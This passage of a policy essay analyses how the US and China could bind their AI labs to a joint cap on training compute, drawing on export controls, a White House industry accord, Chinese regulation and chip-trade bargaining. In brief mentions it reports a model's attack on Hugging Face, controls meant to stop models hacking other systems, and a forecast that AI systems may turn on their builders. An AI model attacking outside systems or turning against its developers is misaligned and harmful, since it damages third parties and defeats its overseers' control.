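The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government examine new models but gives it no power over training. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm that called the change a minor win for the industry. The order explicitly does not authorise officials to require a licence for developing or releasing a model.

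The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned how voluntary this would be in practice, since officials might use the timing of reviews to win concessions from developers. The Center for American Progress has since called the result a "secret, de facto licensing system". In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework agencies had drawn up under the order, and others have sued to obtain it. As long as the text is secret, a Chinese negotiator cannot know what American companies have agreed to do, or whether a review can end in a refusal.

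Export control is the strongest power the US government has used on a model so far. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering the Fable and Mythos models. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company simply by notifying it, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. Anthropic complied the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases for these models, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

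Washington can make a company withdraw a model within a day. But the June letter restricted use by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept training a successor. The letter did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order on an unfinished model might slow the work by taking a lab's foreign researchers off the project. It is unsettled whether the power covers hosted models at all. The Harvard essay raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad. If a court decided that it had not, officials would lose much of their control over closed models.

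On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
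- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

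The accord sets no limit on size or speed, which is a bigger problem for a pledge on restraint than its lack of penalties. Auditors will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass every audit while training the largest model in history. Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign, although they own a good part of the compute that a cap would have to cover.

The government has also begun to demand information. In October, the task force that oversees the accord warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February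 2027. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

Illinois has gone further than the federal government on audits. Its law SB0315, which takes effect in January 2027, requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. But the federal government may try to override it. An earlier executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that the commerce secretary considers onerous, and threatened those states with the loss of some broadband funding, according to Mondaq. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily displace certain state laws. If the pledge relied on Illinois law for its American audits, a court or Congress could end them without either president breaking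 the pledge.

### Courts, Congress and the next president

A US president would probably need authorization from Congress to order a stop to training. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. An AI company ordered to switch off its largest cluster would have strong reason to cite that ruling in a legal challenge, and judges might suspend the order while they considered the case.

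At least one AI company has already shown that it will fight the US government. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, recalls that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use. The government could punish Anthropic but could not make it agree, and Anthropic failed to persuade an appeals court to block the ban temporarily.

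A president can revoke an executive order at any time. Biden signed one in October 2023 that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Any pledge that ran beyond January 2029 would extend into a new president's term, and China could reasonably ask what would hold that president to it.

A treaty would be a firmer promise, but it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Senators also resent presidents who bypass them. At a 2017 hearing, one senator complained that presidents of both parties had increasingly made and ended binding agreements with little input from Congress (U.S. Senate, 2019).

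### What Beijing can order

China's written rules also restrict training less than their reputation suggests. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can question providers about their training data and order a service to stop. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a lab could train a model of any size without filing anything under these rules until launch.

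China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article promises state support for algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't limit training or create a procedure for pausing it. The amendments also raised the highest fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, enough to buy roughly 45 H100 chips in 2025. A company with tens of thousands of chips would hardly notice such a fine and would be hurt far more by losing permission to operate.

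The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Guo Jiakun cited when reporters asked him about slowing down, is guidance. It classifies risks, including loss of control, and recommends measures against them, but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring a recommendation. Chinese negotiators could use the framework's categories to define a dangerous capability, but they would need to write the prohibition somewhere else.

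Beijing's main advantage is that officials can act against a company without waiting for a specific rule. On 2 November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of Ant Group, a payments company that was about to hold the largest share sale in history. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although the Chinese cyberspace regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Within a week the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company 8 billion yuan.

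Didi's case also shows that informal advice can fail. The company heard what officials wanted and listed its shares anyway, presumably because it expected to get away with it. A lab that believed it was weeks from overtaking OpenAI might take the same risk, and the punishment would come after the model had been built.

Informal control is hard to see from abroad. By May, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late that month. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University's commentary puts more weight on American conditions, such as sending the chips through the United States for testing, but it also lists China's regulatory stance among the obstacles. Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay came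 from Beijing's instructions and how much from the buyers' own caution. If Beijing told its labs to stop training, American officials would be just as unsure whether the labs had obeyed.

### When companies and local officials evade Beijing

Bitcoin mining is the best test of how well Beijing can shut down computing because, like AI, it uses large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and was back above a fifth by September. Some miners probably never stopped and only hid their location for a time.

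Local officials sometimes helped. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Chinese state media reported that he had arranged money and electricity for a mining company and had told officials to disguise its power use in their statistics. Local governments want the investment and prestige of AI data centres at least as much as they wanted mines. An official who hid an AI cluster in the same way would deceive Beijing as well as Washington.

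Frontier training needs thousands of chips with fast connections, so it is harder to scatter than mining, and Beijing should have less trouble finding a large AI cluster. China also has few frontier developers. Andrade counts about two dozen frontier organisations across the two countries, whose chief executives governments could summon by name, whereas American trade officials had to deal with some 50,000 exporters. Andrade warns that this advantage will not last, because Chinese labs now sell access to their models across Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and capable open-weight models are spreading.

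Even a few companies can change a government's mind, as Chinese developers may have done before the mild October draft on AI exports. They could also lobby against a pause, particularly if they believed a rival was still training models.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Done within a day in June 2026, by export-control letter | Possible under the filing rules or by informal instruction |
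| Stopping training | No clear power without a new law | No specific rule, but an instruction would probably be enough |
| Who can resist | Companies in court, Congress, the next president | Companies and local officials, usually in private |
| What outsiders see | Lawsuits, leaks and company announcements | Published rules, with little evidence of how officials apply them |

### The broadcaster's two conditions

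In a post, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions for talks. The United States would have to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and prove that any rules bind American companies too. CCTV wanted investigations and outside audits, and it wanted companies such as Anthropic to publish the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms" (probably their checks on users). Observers widely see the post as a signal of China's terms for the September talks, though it is a single post and not a government statement.

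The Center for American Progress replied that the second condition was "mostly already achieved". It cited the restrictions on American models, the coming Illinois audits, and investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general over its model's attack on Hugging Face. The think tank is clearly right about the restrictions.

The rest of the think tank's answer is weaker. It cites state investigations into OpenAI, but the post attacked Anthropic, and the think tank did not know whether the federal government was investigating anyone. The United States had not met the publication condition at all, because the government's own framework was secret. The Illinois audits were more than a year away. The White House accord, signed a few weeks after the think tank's paper, should bring auditors into six companies sooner, but nobody can compel a company to let them finish.

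The Fable order restricted foreigners, including every Chinese citizen, but left Americans legally free to use the model. Officials in Beijing could therefore also take it as proof that Washington controls American companies when it wants to keep technology from foreigners. The order does not prove that Washington would restrain those companies to keep a promise to China.

A fairer verdict would be "partly achieved". The United States has shown that it can interrupt an American company's business at great cost to the company, but it has not produced a published rule that limits what the company may build. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and such a law would answer the broadcaster much better than another letter from the Commerce Department would.

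American negotiators could ask China to meet the second condition too. China has not published the instructions it gives its labs, and no American auditor can read them. If proof that rules bind domestic companies is required for talks, both governments should have to provide it.

On the first condition, the Center for American Progress wants the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of a security threat and widen it later. Andrade's essay offers three candidates: AI that improves itself without human approval, AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction, and AI that carries out cyberattacks autonomously. The last two are relatively easy to separate from competition. The first is harder, because American companies hope to stay ahead by automating research. As the think tank acknowledges, Chinese experts also use several definitions of "loss of control", so a government that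 didn't want an agreement could argue over the wording indefinitely.

### Parallel laws, state responsibility and company pledges

The two countries could each pass a law with the same prohibition. Both did this under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to forbid its people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. The United States joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. An 18-month delay would outlast a one-year AI pledge. The parties would do better to pass their laws first and start the pledge on the day both take effect.

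Identical wording would not make the laws equally strict. An American court might read the prohibition narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons law in 2014, when it threw out the conviction of a woman who had used toxic chemicals against her husband's lover. A Chinese ministry might apply it strictly to a start-up and leniently to a company working on a state project. A $100 million fine might also ruin a small Chinese developer but barely affect Google. Confiscating the forbidden model would be fairer, since each company would lose what it had gained by cheating.

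The pledge could instead make each government responsible for its developers. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is not usually responsible for a private company's conduct unless the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. These rules would suit an AI pledge badly, because Washington could truthfully say that an American company had acted alone, while Beijing could say the same of a Chinese company whether or not it was true. American officials would then have to prove that somebody had given the Chinese company an instruction.

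Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, to which both countries belong, has a better rule. It makes a state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise the companies. The United States is therefore responsible for SpaceX's launches. Under an AI pledge with the same rule, if a national lab broke the cap, its government would be in breach no matter who gave the order, and the other side could suspend its own restraint.

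The objection is that one reckless start-up could then end an agreement between two great powers. A government might accept responsibility more readily if it had a short time to correct the breach by stopping the run, reporting it and sealing the model. But a deadline in days would treat the two countries unequally, because in ten days a full run at Colossus 2 would add 40% of the 10²⁷ FLOP cap, and one at Horinger less than 3%. If the parties instead allowed an overrun of 10% of the cap, the United States would have two and a half days to stop a run at Colossus 2, and China would have about 36 days to stop one at Horinger. American negotiators might dislike having less time, but runs on larger clusters do need to be stopped sooner.

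Company pledges would be the quickest to arrange. The White House accord is an American model, and Andrade notes that leading Chinese labs have also signed a voluntary safety pledge. Each government could promise to punish any company that broke its pledge. Washington could exclude the company from federal contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and Beijing could have state-owned banks and power companies stop dealing with it. But a government could quietly forgive a company whose breach it found useful, so pledges would serve best as a stopgap while legislators worked on the laws.

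### Military and state laboratories

None of these methods works if a government can move a forbidden run to a laboratory the rules don't cover. The White House accord covers six companies. China's generative AI rules exempt work that does not reach the public, and its Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A pledge with the same scope as existing rules would leave out the laboratories that governments control most directly.

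A pledge that covered only commercial training could help either side. A company could train the same model on the same chips under a defence contract. China also has large state-backed institutes, including Gao Wen's Peng Cheng Laboratory. The United States has its Energy Department laboratories and long experience of classified work with private contractors, and the NSA's tests of new models are already classified, so American openness should not reassure Beijing too much.

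The two armed forces will not want to reveal what their models do. They would not have to under a cap on training compute, because each side could declare the size of a military run without declaring its purpose. Inspectors would have more trouble entering a military site than a commercial one. The parties could avoid part of that problem by agreeing to carry out all runs near the cap in declared civilian data centres, even when the armed forces are paying.

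### One clause in two legal systems

A clause that combined these ideas might read:

> No one may carry out a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP in the territory of either party, or elsewhere under its direction or control. This ban applies to companies, armed forces, intelligence agencies and state laboratories. Each party is responsible for a breach as if it had committed the breach itself, unless it stops the run before the run exceeds the cap by 10%, reports it to the other party and seals the resulting model.

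The words "or elsewhere" are meant to cover chips that a company rents or owns abroad. If a Beijing developer trained a model in Malaysia at the Chinese government's request, China would be responsible for the run. The clause as written might not cover a run that the developer undertook on its own initiative, so the parties could add every company headquartered in their territory, as the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips does.

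| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Making the clause law | Congress passes an act and the president signs it | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes a law, or the State Council issues a regulation |
| Stopping a run | The Commerce Department issues an order, which the company can challenge in court | A ministry issues an order, and officials can also instruct the company and its local government informally |
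| Binding the armed forces | The president gives an order, and Congress receives a classified report | The Central Military Commission gives a separate order |
| Changing course later | Congress must repeal the act, though a president could enforce it weakly | The authorities can amend the rule or quietly stop enforcing it |
| Evidence for the other party | The act, court records and a notice of each stop order | The law, written confirmation from the Commission and a notice of each stop order |

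The same clause therefore needs different supporting terms in each country. In the United States, the act should require the training run to stay off while any lawsuit continues. Otherwise a company could keep training for as long as a judge agreed to delay the shutdown. Congress would also need to give the Commerce Department explicit power over domestic training, because export-control law was not written to provide it.

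China would need fewer new powers than the United States, but it would have to keep more written records. Its officials could stop a run by telephone, but a call leaves nothing for the United States to check, so the clause should require a written order with the time, the site and the number of operations completed. Beijing may dislike giving a foreign government a record of how it manages its companies. American companies would similarly object to reports that revealed the size of their training runs to China. The two governments could reduce both objections by reporting only runs that had reached, say, half the cap. At Colossus 2, a full run would reach that point in less than two weeks.

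## Exchanging different concessions and deciding who moves first

Even if both countries enforce the same cap faithfully, it can burden one much more than the other. If negotiators cannot find a single measure that equalises the burden, they could agree on a package in which each side makes a different concession. For example, the United States might license some chip sales while China makes its developers wait six months before publishing model weights. Each government would only have to prefer the package to no deal, even if they disagreed about whether the two steps were worth the same.

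Both sides gain most when each gives up things it values less than the other does. Suppose Washington trades a batch of chips for a six-month wait by Beijing. Washington rates the chips at 3 points and Beijing rates them at 6, while Beijing rates the wait at 4 and Washington rates it at 7. Washington then gives up 3 points and gains 7, and Beijing gives up 4 and gains 6.

### Putting a value on each concession

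A drafter could estimate how each item would affect the two countries' chip stocks, the American lead and the risk of a serious accident or attack. The effect on chip stocks is the easiest to estimate. An Nvidia H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processing speed as an H100, though it has more memory. The table starts from stocks of 2 million H100-equivalents in China and 14 million in the United States. It uses Gan's square-root rule and the earlier 100-point example to estimate how long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped.

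| H200s delivered to China | US to China | China's own research | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 to 1 | No change | 12.0 |
| 200,000 | 6.4 to 1 | 5% faster | 11.7 |
| 600,000 | 5.4 to 1 | 14% faster | 11.2 |
| 2 million | 3.5 to 1 | 41% faster | 10.0 |

On these figures, 600,000 chips would shorten the United States' warning time by a little over three weeks, and 2 million would shorten it by two months. The estimates assume that China would split the new chips between research and customers in the same proportion as its current ones. If it used them all for research, the United States would lose more warning time.

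The two sides would value the same chips differently. An American official might judge them by how many weeks of warning the United States would lose, while a Chinese developer would judge them by how many users it could serve. Officials in Beijing would also ask what happens if Washington later cuts off the supply.

### The October 2025 exchange

The clearest recent example of such a trade had little to do with AI models. On 29 September 2025, the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. According to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025), the rule was meant to stop companies such as Huawei from using affiliates to avoid the restrictions. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) put the number of affected Chinese companies at 20,000.

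Ten days later China announced new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even to ship certain rare earths between two other countries. At the end of October, both governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, listed the two suspensions as one item.

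Several features made the measures easy to exchange. Both were only weeks old, so suspending them returned each country to a position it had recently accepted. Ministries could suspend and reimpose them quickly, without new laws. Each side could see whether the other had complied, because the American rule was public and manufacturers would soon notice if rare earths stopped arriving. And because both suspensions lasted a year, neither government had to work out how to weigh 20,000 companies against a ton of metal.

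This kind of trade can reward a government for making threats. Neither country gave up anything it had in August 2025. Before AI talks, either could announce a harsh new rule just to have something to trade away. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that American officials said in July 2025 that their April ban on Nvidia's H20 chip had been a bargaining chip all along. Negotiators could discourage this tactic by giving no credit for lifting controls imposed after an agreed date.

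The two governments also described their deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims that China would issue general licences amounting to the removal of controls it had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October and to "study and refine specific plans". The White House document also says China would buy at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year until 2028, while MOFCOM mentioned only an expansion of agricultural trade. If the governments issued separate accounts of an AI package, each could accuse the other of breaking a promise the other had never acknowledged, so they would need a single text.

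The exchange has held so far. The American suspension began on 10 November 2025, and Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) reported the next day that the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it. A year later, they extended both suspensions for only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, continues the American suspension until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China announced an extension to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

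The trade also survived the American rule of 19 November on rented chips. Five days after that rule took effect, China extended another suspension, of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January, People's Daily reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may have wanted to protect the wider truce, or it may still have been preparing a reply to the chip rule. The exchange covered particular measures and left both governments free to tighten others.

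An AI pledge would be safer outside this trade truce, which also covers tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl ingredients. If the promises all depended on one another, a poor year for soybean sales could end a limit on training runs.

### Chip sales that Beijing did not want

The United States has already made one large concession on chips without asking for anything visible in return. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, pointed out that Trump had won the trade truce six weeks earlier without offering H200s. He suggested allowing the sales gradually. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips and the expiry date in each licence, so it could withhold the next licence until China made progress on another issue.

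American officials reportedly did something similar in the Middle East. Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly pressed Emirati leaders to make their promised investments first.

There is little sign that Washington held back licences for the Chinese sales to win concessions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

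Beijing did more to limit the sales. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

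Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $890,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government does not want to rely on its main rival for something so important. Rhodium Group also notes that if Washington sells better chips whenever Huawei improves, Beijing gains another reason to support Huawei. So if an American negotiator offers 600,000 chips as a great concession, Beijing may not concede anything in return, even though Alibaba would buy them.

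The two governments also prefer different uses for the chips. Beijing reportedly wants companies to train models on H200s and run finished models on Chinese processors. Under a pledge to restrain training, the United States would want the chips it sells to be used for running models instead. It could offer chips like the H20, which has little processing speed but plenty of memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. Those chips would help Chinese developers serve more users but would compete with the ones Beijing most wants Chinese companies to sell.

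A formula could decide how many chips to release. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes selling only chips about as good as China's own and aiming for an American advantage of around eight or nine to one in total compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January 2026 rule is too generous, because it lets China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, or as many as 2 million. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop all sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

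The number of chips these formulas allow depends on which estimate of the current ratio negotiators accept. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate it at between nine and twelve to one. If it is ten to one and the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, a target of eight to one would allow sales of 350,000 H200s. If it is already seven to one, neither formula allows any sales. Estimates differ even for Huawei's 2025 output. The Trump administration expected 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar has suggested an annual estimate by the intelligence agencies, but one mistake would affect a whole year's orders, and the chips would keep working for years after the mistake was corrected.

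### Older models, money and safety research

American labs could offer Chinese customers access to models that are no longer their best. If the American lead is seven months and both sides advance at the same pace, a three-month-old American model is about four months ahead of China's best. An eight-month-old model is behind, so the offer would be valuable only if the models were fairly new. Chinese developers might distil them. Beijing would also worry about losing access, because Anthropic cut off every foreign user of Fable within a day. Handing over the weights would remove that worry, but the United States could never take them back.

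A payment would leave chips and models where they are. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned $100 billion a year and paid 5% of it to China's six leading AI firms, which together earn about a tenth as much, the $5 billion would raise their competitors' income by half. Congress would probably hate the idea. So far the money has gone the other way, since the United States charges a 25% tariff on H200s shipped through the country to China.

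Tradable permits might be easier to accept than a direct payment. In Plan A, countries limit the growth of compute through a cap-and-trade system, as Rodriguez and Cox describe. If China received more permits than it could use, its companies could sell the rest to American ones. The timing of payment also matters. A promise to share the profits of superintelligence once it exists would be worth little to Beijing, because a country that had won the race could refuse to pay. If payments came every quarter, China would have income to lose for as long as the pledge lasted.

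Published safety research may be the best item to start with, because it lowers the risk for both sides. In Gan's game, matched safety research also extends the period in which both countries would cooperate. Anthropic notes that, as of last year, only three of China's 13 top labs had published any results from safety tests, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An obvious contribution from Chinese labs would be to publish such results, without details that could help an attacker. This would give American officials a good deal of information and require little of the labs.

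Plan A goes much further by requiring companies to publish their training methods. Competitors would then catch up, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit but American officials who want to keep the lead would see as the main drawback. Sharing even narrow safety research would help competitors somewhat, since a better method for controlling a model often makes the model more useful.

| Concession | Effect on chips | Effect on the American lead | Effect on risk | Can the giver reverse it? |
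|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 H200s | China's stock grows 30% | Catch-up time falls by about three weeks | Higher if China uses them for training | Only before delivery |
| A recent American model | None | Shorter if Chinese developers distil it | Slightly higher | Yes, unless the offer includes weights |
| 5% of American AI revenue | None at first | Shorter if the money buys research | Little | Yes, by stopping payments |
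| Safety research from both | None | Slightly shorter | Lower | No |
| Six-month wait for Chinese weights | None | Little | Lower during the wait | Yes, for later models |
| Chinese rare-earth licences | Steadier supplies for American manufacturers | None directly | Little | Yes, within days |

### Whether export controls help or hurt

Supporters of American chip controls argue that China will accept a joint pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. If the United States gave China equal access to chips first, Beijing would have less reason to sign, so they think Washington should lift controls as part of a deal, not before it. They also argue that most of the diplomatic damage to the United States came in 2022, when it imposed the first broad controls, and that lifting them now would not restore the lost trust.

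Critics reply that neither Biden nor Trump imposed controls to obtain a pause, so Beijing has no reason to see the controls as an opening offer. They think the United States already has plenty of leverage over China and that trust is scarcer. Lifting a control, they argue, would restore some trust, though not all. They also compare chips to steel or oil, which armies and civilians both need, so cutting off a country's supply looks more hostile than refusing to sell it fighter jets.

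Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It wants stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which it believes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument has some support in Gan's model, where a longer lag gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But in the same model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control stops cooperating earlier, so a lead large enough to reassure Washington could leave Beijing with little to gain from a pledge.

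Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses to bargain. A foundational control can weaken China, but it is no use in bargaining if Washington will never lift it. American officials have contradicted each other on whether they would trade away chip controls. Bessent told the Senate that the United States would not resume H20 sales in exchange for rare-earth magnets, but Lutnick later suggested that it had done so.

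China also has leverage, and Rhodium Group interprets the H20 decision as partly an acknowledgement of this. The October exchange shows that a country can use its own controls to get relief from the other's, but neither has yet used them to obtain restraint in AI. Washington could test whether that is possible by naming a specific control it would relax and the specific step it wanted in return. The November rule on rented chips would be a good candidate, because it is new and the Commerce Department can grant exceptions case by case. The department might, for instance, license Chinese use of overseas data centres that only run finished models if China accepted a cap on training runs.

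### Moving together or in small steps

When both sides act at the same time, neither has to trust the other for long. The October exchange came close to this, and the 2026 renewals took effect almost together, even though the American agency filed its paperwork four days before China's announcement. Two governments can easily suspend regulations on an agreed date. They could also announce a training pause for the same morning, but each would need time to check that the other's chips had stopped.

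Alternating steps limit what either side can lose. The 2025 deal also covered a separate shipping dispute, in which MOFCOM said China would suspend its countermeasures once the American suspension took effect. A chip deal could work the same way. Suppose the United States released 600,000 H200s in monthly lots of 50,000, and China took an agreed step after each delivery. If China refused to take a step, the United States would have delivered one lot without getting anything in return. By the same calculation as before, one lot shortens China's catch-up time by about two days.

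The drawback is that twelve monthly lots would take a year, in which the world's compute would more than triple at the recent rate. After the last lot, China would also have no further delivery to lose if it failed to take the final step. The parties could avoid this problem by agreeing on the next series before the current one ended.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks the two governments may prefer to begin with farm trade, which he considers simpler than AI or chip controls, and says early results could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But a government could buy soybeans as promised and still hide a data centre. Each side would learn more about how the other behaves on sensitive subjects from easy steps within AI, such as exchanging safety tests.

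Kokotajlo models this kind of cooperation on the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments distrusted each other, and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, yet their staffs stayed in constant contact and traded supplies for military action. He expects an AI deal to involve hundreds of officials on each side working like this and making continual adjustments, instead of a single signing ceremony. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and for the model to apply, American and Chinese leaders would have to fear uncontrolled AI in something like the same way.

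### If the United States regulates first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. He also argues that the United States has a reason to act even if China refuses, because he thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them, whereas nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them.

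Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from the United States. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through their talent, distillation and gaps in the chip controls. China's progress will slow when American models stop improving if it depends mainly on distillation, but it can continue if it depends mainly on rented and smuggled chips. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 does not show which matters more, because the November chip rule and the American measures against distillation came at about the same time.

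The 100-point example illustrates how much the answer matters. Before the 80/20 rule, each country gains 16.7 points a month. If American labs alone adopt the rule, their research slows by 37%. The table leaves out growth in chips.

| Share of China's initial progress from diffusion | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | China's monthly gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 63 | 11.8 |
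| 20% | 67 | 39 | 14.7 |

Kokotajlo is right that China slows down in both cases. With 80% diffusion, the gap eventually settles at about 54 points and the United States stays ahead. With 20%, China slows by only 12% and catches up after nearly two years. A six-month trial would shrink the United States' lead by between a quarter and a third whichever estimate is correct, but an open-ended commitment would keep the United States ahead only if the higher estimate is correct.

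If the United States goes first, it should choose a limit that applies from the start, because in Gan's simulations a rule that slowed the leader mainly near the end did more harm than good.

By moving first, Washington would also meet the Chinese broadcaster's demand for proof that rules bind American companies. But it would give up some bargaining power, since China would already have American restraint without offering anything in return. Congress could preserve part of that power by having the rule expire after six months unless China adopted a matching one. Beijing would then lose that restraint if it waited too long.

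| Step | Who could go first | What the first mover risks |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety tests | Either | A little commercial embarrassment |
| A six-month limit on research compute | United States | A quarter to a third of its lead, and some bargaining power |
| Declaring all chips, including smuggled ones | China | American penalties against the companies that bought them |
| Delivering chips in monthly lots | United States | One lot |
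| A joint cap on training runs | Both on the same day | The time lost before it detects a secret run |

China's riskiest first step would be to declare its chips, because it could not withdraw the information if the deal failed. The United States could reduce that risk by promising in advance not to penalise companies for chips that China declared. It would have to put the promise into law, since Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on a president's word alone.

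## Checking compliance and revising the terms

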